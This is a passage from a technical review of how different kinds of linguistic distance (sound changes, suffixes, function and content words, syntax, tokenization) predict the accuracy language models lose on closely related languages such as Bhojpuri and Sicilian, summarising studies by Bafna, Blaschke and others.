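# Which kinds of linguistic distance predict how much accuracy language models lose on related languages

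## How performance loss and linguistic distance are measured

Language models learn mostly from text in a few well-resourced languages. Many other languages are closely related to one of these. For example, Bhojpuri, Magahi, Maithili and Awadhi resemble Hindi, and Sicilian resembles Italian. A model that works well in the reference language (Hindi, Italian) often has some ability in the related variety (Bhojpuri, Sicilian) even zero-shot, meaning without training or examples in that variety for the task. It usually does worse in the related variety, sometimes much worse. In *Evaluating Large Language Models along Dimensions of Language Variation*, Bafna, Murray and Yarowsky (2024) noted that there are about 3,800 written languages and that even the multilingual models of the time covered only about 100. For many of the rest, a model has to rely mainly on its knowledge of a neighbouring language.

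Research on this loss asks which differences between the two languages cause it. One short sentence, "the daughter told the mother", contains all the main candidates. Mundotiya, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistic Resources for Bhojpuri, Magahi and Maithili*, give it in Hindi and Bhojpuri:

| | daughter | (subject marker) | mother | to | told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | *beṭī* | *ne* | *mā̃* | *se* | *kahā* |
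| Bhojpuri | *dhiyavā* | none | *māī* | *se* | *kahalas* |

The two words for "mother" are variants of one word and differ in sound and spelling. The verb keeps its stem, *kah-*, but its suffix changes from *-ā* to *-alas*. Hindi marks the subject here with *ne*, a function word (one of the small, closed set of words, such as articles and prepositions, that mark grammar), but Bhojpuri has no such marker. "Daughter" is a content word, one that carries most of its own meaning, and Bhojpuri uses a different word for it, with a suffix *-vā* that works somewhat like English "the". The only word that is the same in both languages is *se*.

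Function words can also change form instead of disappearing. Hindi *aur* ("and") corresponds to *ā* in a Maithili test sentence from *DialUp! Modeling the Language Continuum* (2025) by Bafna, Chang and colleagues. The mix of changes varies from sentence to sentence. In "Mohan read the book", Hindi *Mohan ne kitāb paṛhī* and Bhojpuri *Mohan kitāb paṛhalas* differ only in the marker *ne*, which the Bhojpuri sentence lacks, and the verb's suffix. A low score on Bhojpuri therefore does not show which kind of change caused the loss, so researchers need to measure the loss and each kind of difference separately.

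### The size of the loss

Raw drops in score do not compare well across tasks, because tasks have different scales and different floors. Bafna and colleagues (2024) divide the drop by the most the model could lose before it was merely guessing:

performance loss = (reference score − variety score) / (reference score − chance score)

The chance score is what blind guessing would earn: 0 for translation, 33.3% for a question with three possible answers, 50% for a question with two. A loss of 0% means that the model does as well in the variety as in the reference language, and 100% means that it does no better than guessing. (The equation in the paper has the opposite sign, but its results give losses as positive numbers.)

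For translation, the score is BLEU, which rates a machine translation from 0 to 100 by how many of its words and short word sequences also appear in a human translation of the same sentence. Bafna and colleagues had BLOOMZ, an open multilingual model with about 7 billion parameters, translate into English. Since the model is fluent in English, a low score mostly reflects poor comprehension of the input. It scored 56.44 on Hindi and 37.03 on Awadhi, a loss of (56.44 − 37.03) / 56.44 = 34.4%.

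The chance score makes more difference in a task with fixed answers. In XNLI, an inference test, the model has to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. BLOOMZ got 51% right in Hindi. If it got 45% in a related variety (an invented figure), the drop would be 6 points, or 12% of the raw score. But its Hindi score was only 17.7 points above the 33.3% expected from guessing, so the loss adjusted for chance would be 6 / 17.7, or about 34%, the same as for Awadhi translation.

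That narrow margin also magnifies noise. Each evaluation used 300 test items, so one changed answer on Hindi XNLI moves the loss by almost 2 percentage points. Prompt wording has a far larger effect. XNLI scores differed by up to 15 points between the best and worst prompts the team tried, which is nearly the whole gap between the Hindi score and guessing. Translation losses are more reliable for this reason, though the formula can produce odd results there too. BLOOMZ scored 47.01 BLEU on Galician and 42.91 on Spanish, the reference language, which gives a loss of −9.6%. Bafna and colleagues suspected that Galician test sentences had leaked into the training data.

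Other studies do not fix a reference language. *Analyzing the Effect of Linguistic Similarity on Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Blaschke, Fedzechkina and ter Hoeve, 2025) held the test language constant and varied the training language, covering 263 languages and three tasks: labelling parts of speech, analysing sentence structure and classifying topics. It calculated the correlation between score and training-language similarity separately for each test language, then averaged the results. This avoids comparing scores across test sets, which differ in difficulty, for instance because longer sentences are harder to analyse. But a correlation of 0.57 in this design describes how well a similarity measure ranks possible training languages for a given test language. It cannot be converted into a performance loss, such as the number of points a model loses on Bhojpuri because it learned from Hindi.

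### Comparing words and comparing catalogues

Measures of linguistic distance fall into two families. Form measures compare words or texts. The simplest, edit distance, counts the letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one word into another, and often divides the count by the length of the longer word. Italian *liberi*, "free", is *libbiri* in the Sicilian sample text on *Sicilian (lu sicilianu)*, a page of Omniglot, an online guide to writing systems. One insertion and one replacement over seven letters make a distance of 0.29. For "tree", Italian *albero* and Sicilian *àrvulu*, the distance is 0.83 even without counting the accent, because five of the six letters differ. Yet these two words are cognates, descendants of the same older word, and some of their differences are regular. Italian *libro*, "book", also has a final *u* in Sicilian *libbru*, but edit distance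 counts this recurring difference in full.

Overlap measures compare two texts without pairing their words. Researchers list the distinct items of one kind in each text (letters, three-letter sequences or whole words), then divide the number of items in common by the number of distinct items in the two texts combined. For example, *liberi* contains the sequences *lib*, *ibe*, *ber* and *eri*, and *libbiri* contains *lib*, *ibb*, *bbi*, *bir* and *iri*. They share one of eight distinct sequences, an overlap of 0.125. Two form measures can therefore disagree sharply about a single pair of words, although in practice researchers compute overlap on whole datasets. Overlap also depends on the script. Hindi and Urdu are very close in speech, but their letters hardly overlap because Hindi uses the Devanagari script and Urdu a Perso-Arabic one.

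Word lists avoid that problem. The Automated Similarity Judgment Program (ASJP) has compiled short lists of basic vocabulary for thousands of languages in a common sound notation. Gerhard Jäger calculated scores from these lists, accounting for patterns in how sounds correspond across languages, and Blaschke and colleagues based their measure of lexical similarity on those scores.

Typological measures compare the structural features of languages rather than their words, such as where the verb stands or whether a language has tone. Grambank records 195 grammatical features for several thousand languages. URIEL, which researchers usually consult through lang2vec, merges several databases on syntax and sound, and covers over 7,000 languages according to *Modality Matching Matters* (2025). The simplest calculation represents each language as a row of ones and zeros. Blaschke and colleagues computed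 the share of features on which two languages agree, skipping those with a missing value. *Untangling the Influence of Typology, Data and Model Architecture* (2025) instead used the cosine of the angle between the two rows, with 104 syntactic features from URIEL or 113 from Grambank.

The Hindi and Bhojpuri sentence shows how the families of measures differ. Mundotiya and colleagues list the kind of features that typological catalogues contain. Both languages lack tone and put the verb last, but only Hindi has the construction with *ne*, and only Bhojpuri adds a classifier to numerals, a small word or ending that goes with counted things. A typological distance counts the absence of *ne* as one changed feature, however many sentences it affects, and ignores the switch from *beṭī* to *dhiyavā*. This is a serious limitation for close relatives, which agree on most features and differ mainly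 in their words and endings. Bafna and colleagues left syntax out of their 2024 study because few core syntactic features change within a language family.

Databases such as URIEL also supply genealogical and geographic distances, which can differ from both types of measure. Mundotiya and colleagues group Bhojpuri, Magahi and Maithili with Bengali and Odia by descent, with Hindi as a more distant relative. Long contact with Hindi has made this grouping less clear. A model that receives Bhojpuri text in Devanagari may still benefit more from Hindi, which uses the same script, than from Bengali, which has its own.

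Ready-made distances are popular largely because they are convenient, but their quality is uneven. *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) notes that the usual toolkits cover thousands of languages with little computation, and that researchers widely use them to choose a training language. Blaschke and colleagues found that lang2vec's precomputed distances wrongly give the maximum value for some languages, so they calculated their own. Even with the recalculated distances, Grambank and the syntactic part of lang2vec, which measure roughly the same thing, correlated at only 0.61.

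A single distance also discards information about which features differ. *Zero-Compute Cross-Lingual Transferability Estimation Using Typological Feature Proxies* (2026) compared several measures as predictors of transfer between pairs of languages. Overlap in character sequences had the highest rank correlation, at 0.225, compared with 0.148 for lang2vec distance and 0.142 for whole-word overlap, but all of these are weak. A statistical model given the typological features separately explained 49% of the variation in pairs held out for testing, against about 4% for the best single distance. Some of that advantage may come from the model recognising particular language families by their features. Even so, the gap is wide enough that a poor result for "typological distance" is only weak evidence that typology is irrelevant.

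### Two meanings of "phonological distance"

Researchers use "phonological distance" for two different things, and much of the apparent disagreement about sound comes from mixing them.

In historical linguistics, and in the work of Bafna and colleagues, the term refers to regular sound changes between cognates. A sound that changes in a certain context changes in every word where that context occurs. In one of their examples, *d* becomes *t* when it follows *a* at the end of a word. The distance is the share of pairs of sound and context in which the sound has changed, and a single change can alter the spelling of many words.

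Typological databases compare sound systems rather than individual words. Lang2vec has one set of features for the sounds in a language (its inventory) and another for general properties of the sound system. If a variety of Italian swapped every *p* and *b*, its inventory would still match that of standard Italian, so their inventory distance would be zero, but much of its vocabulary would look misspelled. Real sound changes can affect both the inventory and the vocabulary, but to very different degrees. Where Italian has *bello*, "beautiful", Sicilian has *beḍḍu*, with a consonant that standard Italian lacks. This change adds one sound to the inventory but alters every word with the same history.

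Blaschke and colleagues report that phonological and inventory similarity generally correlate weakly with transfer, while Bafna and colleagues report that sound changes cause steep losses. These findings are compatible because two languages can have very similar sound systems and still spell most of their inherited words differently.

A text model receives only spelling, so Bafna and colleagues call their 2024 measure "phonological/orthographic". *DialUp!* points out that many pronunciation differences between Arabic dialects do not show up in writing. A distance based on speech would therefore overstate the differences the model has to handle. It would understate them where two varieties pronounce a word alike but follow different spelling conventions.

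### What reaches the model

Before most language models process text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into subword tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary that its developers derived from a large sample of text. The tokenizer usually keeps a frequent word as one token and splits a rare word into several. For example, it might keep Italian *liberi* as a single token but split Sicilian *libbiri* into *lib*, *bi* and *ri*.

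The difference matters because the model learns a separate internal representation for each token. What it learned about *liberi* in training is attached to that token, while the pieces of *libbiri* carry associations from the unrelated words in which they occur. The 2024 paper by Bafna and colleagues is subtitled "A Systematik Invesdigation uv Cross-lingual Generalization". An English reader can sound this out and hardly slows down, but a model has to infer from the pieces and the surrounding words that *invesdigation* means *investigation*, and in a related variety many of the surrounding words have changed too.

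When that reconstruction fails, the model may treat an ordinary word as a name. The Hindi phrase *adhyayan karne par*, "on studying", is *adhyayan kailā par* in Bhojpuri, which uses a different form of the verb "do". In an example from *DialUp!*, the translation model M2M-100 translated the Bhojpuri as "the study on Kila revealed".

Another way to measure distance is to run the same sentences in both languages through the model's tokenizer and divide the number of tokens in the variety by the number in the reference language. Unlike edit distance or a Grambank score, this ratio depends on the model as well as the languages, because another tokenizer would split the same words in different places.

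### Three views of the loss

Bafna and colleagues argue that the loss follows separate, measurable distances in sounds, suffixes, content words and function words. They tested this with artificial languages made by altering a reference language. Blaschke and colleagues argue that which distance predicts the loss best depends on the task and on the form of the model's input. A third view is that much of what looks like an effect of distance is explained by exposure, the amount of training text in the variety or a close relative.

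## The view that loss follows separate, measurable distances

This view is hard to test on real language varieties. They differ from the reference language in several ways at once, and a model may score well on a variety because its training data included some text in it, rather than because it can generalise from the related language. There are also too few real varieties. Measuring how accuracy loss grows with suffix change alone would require a series of varieties that differ from Hindi by increasing amounts in their suffixes and match it in everything else, each with its own test set.

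Bafna and colleagues avoided these problems by generating artificial language varieties. Their program takes ordinary text in a reference language and changes one kind of unit with a chosen probability, the noise rate θ. If the reference language is Hindi, the text is unchanged at θ = 0 and drifts further from Hindi as θ rises. Because the program alters an existing test set, the original answers stay valid, so the English translation of a Hindi sentence also serves as the translation of the altered sentence. No model can have been trained on the artificial variety.

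This view would be useful in practice if loss rises predictably with θ for each kind of change and researchers can work out a real variety's θ from a list of word pairs. They could then explain a low score on Maithili, estimate a score for a variety that has no test set, and decide whether a dictionary or a spelling converter would help more.

### Four ways to alter a text

The process for sounds has the most steps. The program first converts each letter into a speech sound, choosing at random when a letter has several possible sounds. For each combination of a sound and the letters on either side, it changes the sound with probability θ, treating the edge of a word as a letter. A consonant becomes a similar one, usually one that differs in a single property such as voicing (*f* to *v*), while a vowel can become almost any other vowel. The program then converts the new sound back into the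 original script and makes the same change wherever the combination occurs.

To change suffixes, the program collects the most frequent endings of content words (150 for Hindi) and alters each with probability θ. It makes each new ending by applying the sound process to the old one at a rate of 0.5, so the result usually resembles the original. Every word with the old ending then gets the new one. The endings are common strings of letters that no linguist has checked. In one French example, *soleil* ("sun") became *soleel*, although *-eil* is not a suffix in that word.

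Bafna and colleagues drew their list of function words from texts with a part-of-speech label on every word. The program runs each selected function word through the sound process, again at 0.5. Bafna and colleagues reason that function words in related languages are probably distant cognates of similar length.

All remaining words count as content words, and the program replaces each selected one entirely. It draws the replacement's length from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the length of the original, so the replacement for an eight-letter word usually has between five and eleven letters. A simple statistical model of three-letter sequences then generates a word of that length that looks plausible but does not exist in the reference language.

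An invented English example shows the four processes on one sentence:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | the farmer was feeding the horses near the farm |
| Sounds | the varmer was feeding the horsez near the varm |
| Suffixes | the farmar was feedenk the horses near the farm |
| Function words | dhi farmer vos feeding dhi horses near dhi farm |
| Content words | the tolvish was feeding the brandem near the farm |

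In the second row, *f* has become *v* at the start of a word before *a*. This changes *farmer* and *farm* but not *feeding*, where the next letter is *e*. At the end of a word, *s* has become *z* after *e*, which changes *horses* but not *was*. The last row is much harder to read, since a reader can't tell from *brandem* that it means horses. The program also replaces each word form separately, so *farmer* no longer looks related to *farm*.

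The real output looks similar. With a rate of 0.5 for function words and 0.3 for content words, an English sentence about foster care began "Foster cyal es constaines du provide ayl the necessities". BLOOMZ recovered "foster care" and "necessities" but added that the government provides the care, though the original sentence does not mention a government.

### The experiment and its main result

Bafna and colleagues altered seven languages: Hindi, Indonesian, Arabic, German, French, Spanish and English. BLOOMZ's proficiency in these varies widely. German, for example, makes up only 0.21% of its training text. The team tested the model on three tasks: translation into English, the inference test XNLI, and XStoryCloze, in which the model reads a four-sentence story and picks the better of two endings. They had tried other tests, but BLOOMZ scored too close to chance in many languages for them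 to measure a loss. On a multilingual version of the exam benchmark MMLU, which has four options per question, it scored 30% in Hindi, where guessing would score about 25%.

XNLI has no Indonesian, and XStoryCloze has no German or French. Translation covers all seven languages, but for English the task is to restore altered English to its normal form. BLOOMZ scored 99.53 BLEU on the unaltered English text by copying it.

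For each language and task, every test used the same 300 items, with English instructions and no worked examples. The translation prompt described altered text as "a dialect of" the reference language, but named only the language for clean text. The dialect wording worked better on altered text, so the reported losses are probably slightly smaller than they would be with a single prompt. The nearly 900 evaluations took only about 220 hours of computing on single graphics processors.

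The main result is that mean loss across languages rose roughly linearly with the noise rate, for all the noise types and all three tasks. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.2 added about as much loss as raising it from 0.4 to 0.5, and there was no obvious threshold below which small differences did no harm. For a given noise type, the slope was about the same in each task, which Bafna and colleagues took as a sign that loss depends mainly on the distance between the languages and much less on the task. Real related varieties broadly followed the same trends.

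The straight lines describe averages. For most settings the team generated a single artificial language, and θ does not determine which units change, so one variety may lose an important word that another keeps. To measure this variation, the team generated ten artificial languages at the same rate for Hindi and Arabic. The standard deviation of the loss was about 4 percentage points in translation and between 9 and 16 in the other two tasks. Even a deviation of 10 points is fairly small in raw scores, corresponding to 1.8 points of accuracy on Hindi XNLI. Averaging ten runs per rate made the jagged XNLI lines for Hindi and Arabic much smoother.

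The method can estimate a model's score over hundreds of sentences in a variety, but it cannot predict whether the model will handle a particular sentence well. BLOOMZ, for example, sometimes translated a heavily altered sentence well and failed on one with few changes.

### How to compare the slopes

The slope of each line gives the loss per unit of θ. A rate of 0.1 means something different for each kind of change, so the kind with the steepest line does not necessarily do the most damage.

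A rate of 0.1 for sounds changes one in ten combinations of a sound and its neighbours. A seven-letter word contains seven such combinations. If they change independently, the word stays intact with a probability of 0.9⁷, or about 48%, so more than half of seven-letter words look different. For suffixes, the same rate changes one common ending in ten and leaves the stems readable. For content words, it makes one word in ten unrecognisable and leaves the rest unchanged.

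Bafna and colleagues therefore compared slopes directly only between function words and content words, since both rates are shares of words. For the other types they read each slope against the range of θ in real related varieties. As a calculation:

expected loss from one kind of change = slope × estimated distance

This product does not depend on the unit. If someone redefined a sound change so that every θ halved, the slope would double and the expected loss would stay the same.

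Which kind of linguistic difference does the most harm depends on the varieties being compared. Suppose, with invented slopes, that a model loses 4 percentage points of accuracy for every 0.01 of sound change and 0.6 points for every 0.01 of suffix change. Per unit of distance, sound change is then almost seven times as harmful. But *DialUp!*, the 2025 follow-up from the same group, used 0.05 for sounds and 0.3 for suffixes as average distances between a related variety and its reference language. At those distances, the expected losses are 20 points for sounds and 18 for suffixes. At the paper's figures for a reasonable maximum, 0.07 and 0.5, the losses are 28 and 30 points, so suffix change does slightly more harm.

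### What the design leaves out

Syntax is the largest omission. Bafna and colleagues argued that it rarely changes among close relatives, and pointed out that 10 to 15 features can describe a language's core syntax. With so few possible changes, syntactic distance cannot increase smoothly.

Studies of English dialects suggest that grammar still deserves attention. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) also changed one thing at a time, in this case grammatical rules. They used software that rewrites standard American English using documented features of other varieties, and tested Gemma-2B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini on three sets of questions. When all the rules for Singaporean English were applied, accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell by 3.1 to 5.6 points depending on the model.

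They then looked at three rules that caused especially large losses. One uses *it* for *there* ("it's a problem" for "there's a problem"), another drops *is* or *are* before a noun phrase ("she a doctor"), and the third uses *y'all* for *you*. On the questions where a rule applied, that rule alone accounted for at least 45% of the loss caused by the full dialect, and for 64–85% in the American dialects.

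Those shares need some caution because Pan and colleagues calculated them only on questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English. A correct guess therefore counts as a loss if the model guesses differently the second time. On MMLU, for example, Gemma-2B lost 21.6 points in Singaporean English by this measure, yet its accuracy on all the altered questions was 34.1%, the same as in standard English.

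The three rules also have less to do with word order than the word "grammar" suggests, since each replaces or drops a function word. In the artificial languages of Bafna and colleagues, function words can change form but never disappear, so these languages can't model the absence of the Hindi marker *ne* in Bhojpuri. Pan and colleagues did find that one change of word order, moving a prepositional phrase to the front of the sentence, lowered accuracy in all three models, whereas dropping *the* rarely did.

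*Trans-EnV* (2025) extended this feature-by-feature rewriting to 18 English dialects and 20 varieties of second-language learners' English, and tested seven models on six benchmarks. It changed only about two features per question on average, so its altered questions are much closer to standard English than most of the artificial languages are to their sources.

The artificial languages also leave out shifts in meaning. Two related languages often share a word but use it differently, or prefer different synonyms, so a reader who knows one language may misunderstand a familiar word in the other. Bafna and colleagues suggested modelling this by swapping words for synonyms at a given rate. *DialUp!* later tested a similar method as training material for five language families and found no significant gain, but it did not measure how much loss the shifts cause.

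The program also handles only part of word structure. It alters endings but not prefixes, and it cannot deliberately change the pattern of vowels inside a word, as Arabic does to form many of its words. It also picks among similar sounds at random, although some sound changes are much more common than others in a given language family.

Related varieties usually keep the names of people and places, but the program may alter them like any other word. In one Spanish sentence, *Montevideo* became *Montevidyo*. This smaller flaw makes the artificial text somewhat harder than a real variety at the same distance.

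All the loss curves come from BLOOMZ, a 2022 model. Bafna and colleagues expected the lines for individual languages to differ in other models, and adding a few worked examples to the prompt might also change the results. The slopes are best read as measurements of this one model. The more general claim is that such slopes exist and are roughly constant.

### Later work with controlled languages

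Later studies have mostly used the noise processes for other purposes instead of measuring the curves again on newer models. *DialUp!* used them to alter text in six reference languages, trained the translation model M2M-100 and the language model Aya-23 on the result, and tested both on real related varieties. On varieties that the models had translated poorly, the average gain was up to 4.1 BLEU for M2M-100 and 3.2 for Aya-23. Training on text with random changes to letters and words gained only 0.4 and 0.1. This is good evidence that the artificial changes resemble real ones in some way that affects model performance, at least outside Arabic, where M2M-100 gained only one point.

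The same work gives reason to doubt how separate the distances are. The processes for suffixes and function words both apply the sound process at a high rate to certain parts of the text. For the relatives of Hindi, training on sound noise alone, at a suitable rate, produced nearly the same gains as training on all three processes together. The team concluded that the models had mostly learned to decode sound changes, wherever in a word they occurred. Changes to suffixes and function words may still cause different amounts of loss, because the two carry different information. But three of the four distances describe where a change of form occurs, and only the replacement of content words is a different kind of change.

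Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, put the sound process to a stricter test by comparing it with random letter errors. They continued training Llama-2-7B on German, Italian and Arabic web text altered with either the sound process or letter errors (at most one per word). They matched the strength of the two alterations so that the tokenizer broke up the altered words to a similar degree. They then trained simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the standard language and tested them on dialects.

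Random errors did better than sound changes in eight of the nine combinations of language and task. In German, for instance, accuracy at recognising what a user wants was 71.2% with random errors, 67.4% with sound changes and 61.1% for the original model. So a model can become more robust to dialects without training on regular, linguistically plausible changes. The random noise in *DialUp!* probably did so much worse because it was harsher, replacing whole words with unrelated ones as well as altering letters. Gains from training are therefore weaker evidence that the sound process is realistic than the *DialUp!* results alone would suggest.

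Other researchers have built controlled languages to study how transfer arises in training. In *An In-Vitro Study on Cross-Lingual Generalization in Language Models* (2026), Cosma generated two languages with the same grammar and concepts but different words, and varied the distance between their word stems on a scale from 0 to 1. The training text left out a quarter of the descriptive words in the smaller language, to test whether the model could produce them from what it had learned in the larger one. Over 700 training runs, the similarity of the words mattered less than whether the tokenizer split them into pieces that both languages shared. A larger token vocabulary often made transfer worse, because it turned more words into single tokens found in only one language.

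These were small models trained on a toy grammar, but the result is directly relevant to the slopes. If the tokenizer determines how much of the resemblance between languages is available to the model, the same θ can cause different losses in two models that know the reference language equally well.

Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, removed linguistic distance altogether by training models on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own set of tokens. They planted made-up facts in the training text, such as a company that sells silver-plated bicycles, and varied how often each fact appeared in each copy. They estimated how much one appearance in the second copy improved answers in the first, as a percentage of the improvement from one appearance in the first. A score of 100% would mean that an appearance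 in either copy helped equally. The score, averaged over both directions, was −2.6%, which is zero apart from noise. A model with 7 billion parameters did no better, at −1.5%.

Gaber and colleagues then made matching tokens share part of their internal representation. The score was still only 8.6% when the tokens shared 20% of it, but rose to 82.7% when they shared 50%. This looks more like a threshold than the straight lines that Bafna and colleagues reported.

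The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Gaber and colleagues measured whether facts pass between languages while a model is learning both. Bafna and colleagues measured how well a trained model reads altered text, which still consisted of tokens the model knew and kept many words unchanged. The straight lines may well depend on this overlap. They describe close relatives in the same script well, but there is little reason to extend them to a pair such as Hindi and Urdu, which share almost no written tokens.

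## The view that the best predictor depends on the task and the model's input

A developer who wants a part-of-speech tagger for Bhojpuri but has no labelled Bhojpuri text has to train it on another language. Much of the research on linguistic distance is about how to choose that language, and it has found that the best predictor varies by task, with similar grammar helping in one and shared spelling in another. If that holds generally, the rate at which accuracy falls with distance in translation may not apply to other tasks, and the main cause of a low score on Bhojpuri would depend on the task.

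### Contradictory results before 2025

In *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning*, Lin and colleagues (2019) trained a statistical model to rank possible training languages for four tasks. Word overlap was a good predictor for part-of-speech tagging, but syntactic distance contributed little to the rankings for either tagging or parsing (analyzing sentence structure). Lauscher and colleagues (2020), however, found that syntactic similarity was important.

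Differences in their designs could explain this. Lin and colleagues compared 30 to 60 training languages and, where possible, added data from the test language. A related language with similar grammar probably helps a tagger less when the tagger is also trained on the test language. Lauscher and colleagues used one training language and 8 to 14 test languages, so their correlations also reflected differences in how hard the tests were.

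Results on shared vocabulary conflicted too. Srinivasan and colleagues (2021) found that it mattered more for tasks that label single words than for tasks that label sentences, and Ahuja and colleagues (2022) found the reverse. According to a later review, *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), shared vocabulary can reduce transfer in some tasks.

*Towards a Common Understanding of Contributing Factors for Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Philippy, Guo and Haddadan, 2023) surveys this literature and reports similarly contradictory findings on other similarity measures, training data size and model design. It recommends testing many languages, preferably real rather than synthetic ones. Blaschke and colleagues followed that advice, while Bafna and colleagues chose synthetic languages for the control they offer.

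### 263 languages and three tasks

Blaschke and colleagues took their two grammatical tasks from Universal Dependencies, a collection of texts in which linguists have marked each word's part of speech and its grammatical link to another word. They tested existing taggers and parsers for 70 training languages on 153 test languages. On average, the parsers attached 78.4% of words to the right word with the right label when the training and test languages were the same, and 20.6% when they differed. Tagging accuracy fell from 93.4% to 43.0%.

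For the third task, a classifier had to assign sentences to one of seven topics. The same sentences exist in 194 languages, and the team trained on each language and tested on all of them. They did this with three kinds of input:

- counts of letter sequences, from one to four letters long
- the same counts after software had converted every script to Latin letters
- numerical representations of each sentence from mBERT, a multilingual model that had already learned from text in 104 languages

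The taggers and parsers also used mBERT, together with representations of letters and words learned from a single language.

The team compared the scores with ten measures of similarity. One of these, the size of the training set, hardly mattered. The table gives the average correlations within each test language.

| Task and input | Strongest correlation | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | syntax (lang2vec), 0.57 | Grambank features, 0.42; shared words, 0.34 |
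| Tagging | syntax (lang2vec), 0.37 | shared words, 0.33 |
| Topics, letter sequences | shared trigrams, 0.65 | shared letters, 0.49; lexical similarity, 0.49 |
| Topics, converted to Latin letters | lexical similarity, 0.61 | shared trigrams, 0.55; descent, 0.55 |
| Topics, mBERT | shared letters, 0.27 | all weaker |

(A trigram is a sequence of three letters.) The averages are somewhat conservative because the team counted statistically insignificant correlations as zero. They also hide differences between test languages. For Bhojpuri, syntactic similarity correlated at 0.81 with parsing scores and 0.47 with tagging scores.

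The correlations for sound systems were weak, except for similarity of sound inventories in the classifiers that used letter sequences. According to Blaschke and colleagues, this is because languages with similar inventories also tend to share letter sequences.

The results for letter sequences follow almost directly from the classifier's design. It might learn that sentences containing *hosp* are usually about health, but it can use this in another language only if *hosp* appears there too. It has no information about word order, so syntax could hardly have been the best predictor of its accuracy. Converting the scripts confirmed that the classifier relies on literal matches. Once all the texts used the same letters, the correlation with shared letters dropped from 0.49 to 0.11.

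No single measure was enough to predict the scores. In a statistical model that included all the measures, most of them contributed independently. Both grammatical measures helped to predict parsing scores, although they overlap in content. Even the similarity of sound inventories helped to predict tagging scores, though this analysis covered only 19 training and 31 test languages because it needed complete data for every pair.

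The choice of measure also matters less in practice than the correlations suggest. When parsers are trained on the language most similar to the target, they score on average 7 points below those trained on the best available language if similarity is measured by syntax, 8 points if it is measured by vocabulary or descent, and 13 if it is measured by either of the sound-system measures. Trying the three most similar languages and keeping the best reduces the gap to 3 points for both syntax and vocabulary. The choice probably matters less because the measures give similar results for very close relatives. In this sample, all closely related languages were also syntactically similar, while distant relatives and unrelated languages varied.

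### Separating the task from the input

Syntax is the best predictor for parsing and trigrams are the best for topic classification, but these two cases differ in both task and input. Comparing the full pattern of scores across language pairs is a better way to separate the two effects. Blaschke and colleagues found that the two topic classifiers based on letter sequences had similar patterns, with a correlation of 0.68. When mBERT's representations replaced the letter sequences, with the task and sentences unchanged, the correlation fell to 0.28, or 0.36 with converted scripts. Yet the mBERT topic classifier correlated at 0.64 with the taggers, which also use mBERT but do a quite different task. In these experiments, the input shaped transfer at least as much as the task did.

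Parsing and tagging scores came from the same models and texts, and their patterns correlated at 0.86, but syntactic similarity predicted parsing much better than tagging. That makes sense, because a parser has to work out how words relate to each other, while a tagger can often rely on the word alone. With mBERT as input, no measure predicted topic classification accuracy well, and accuracy depended more on which languages mBERT was trained on.

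*Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer* extended the comparison to ten tasks and two multilingual models, XLM-R and mT5. It measured how far, in percent, the score fell below the score from the best available training language. The results show that the best single distance can change even when the task stays the same. On the topic test that Blaschke and colleagues used, it was descent for XLM-R (23.9% below the best score) and script for mT5 (13.0%). On another topic test, which covers far more low-resource languages, geographic distance was best for both models.

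For XLM-R on the first of these tests, always training on English worked better than choosing the training language by any of the distances, with a gap of only 13.0%. A plain average of six distances beat the best single distance in six of the nine combinations of model and task with the widest language coverage. A developer who doesn't know which distance suits a new task can therefore do fairly well without finding out. These results support the view that the best predictor varies, but they limit how much the variation matters for choosing a training language.

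### Maths, comprehension and translation

All of these results concern classifiers, taggers and parsers trained for one task. People now mostly use large models that have already learned many languages, so the question is now which languages those models handle badly.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Translation All You Need?*, gave ChatGPT and Llama-2-70B-Chat school maths problems in ten languages, prompting each model in five ways. They compared accuracy in each language with that language's distance from English. Accuracy was lower in languages whose syntax is further from English, with strong correlations of −0.69 to −0.84 across all ten combinations of model and prompt. Distance between sound systems did not correlate significantly with accuracy (−0.23 to 0.12).

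The losses came largely from difficulty understanding the questions. When ChatGPT reasoned in English about the original questions, it solved 70.5% in high-resource languages and 47.1% in low-resource ones. With the questions translated into English by Google Translate, it solved 74.7% and 72.7%. But the study did not separate syntactic distance from the amount of training text, and ten languages would hardly be enough to do so. If the languages with little training text also tend to be those least like English, part of the correlation with syntactic distance is due to the amount of text.

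*Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (2026) compared human readers with several models, including GPT-4o and Grok-3, on comprehension. In most cases, lexical distance from the strongest languages fitted the models' accuracy slightly better than grammatical distance did. Because the margin was small, this is weak evidence that accuracy in comprehension and maths depends on different kinds of distance.

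In translation, the best predictor varied between models. *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) tested 15 models on 22 language pairs and scored the output with COMET, a program trained to estimate translation quality. The correlation between COMET scores and syntactic distance ranged from −0.18 for Gemma-3-27B to −0.59 for a version of Qwen trained to reason. Geographic distance was the best of the six distances for two NLLB translation models, with correlations of −0.52 and −0.50. Phonological distance again predicted little, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.27.

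With 22 pairs, a correlation needs to reach about 0.42 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only about a third of the models' syntactic correlations did. The distance here is also between the two languages of a translation, such as Chinese and French, rather than between a variety and its reference language. It probably reflects how much the model has to rearrange the sentence.

### When other things matter more than distance

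In some tasks, linguistic distance barely predicts how well a model does on other languages. In *Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers*, Yamauchi and Katsurai (2026) trained four models to label each sentence of a scientific abstract as background, objective, method, result or conclusion. They trained each model on one of nine languages at a time and tested it on the other eight, which gave 72 language pairs. A combined measure of linguistic similarity had no consistent correlation with the scores, and for Qwen2.5-3B the correlation was −0.04.

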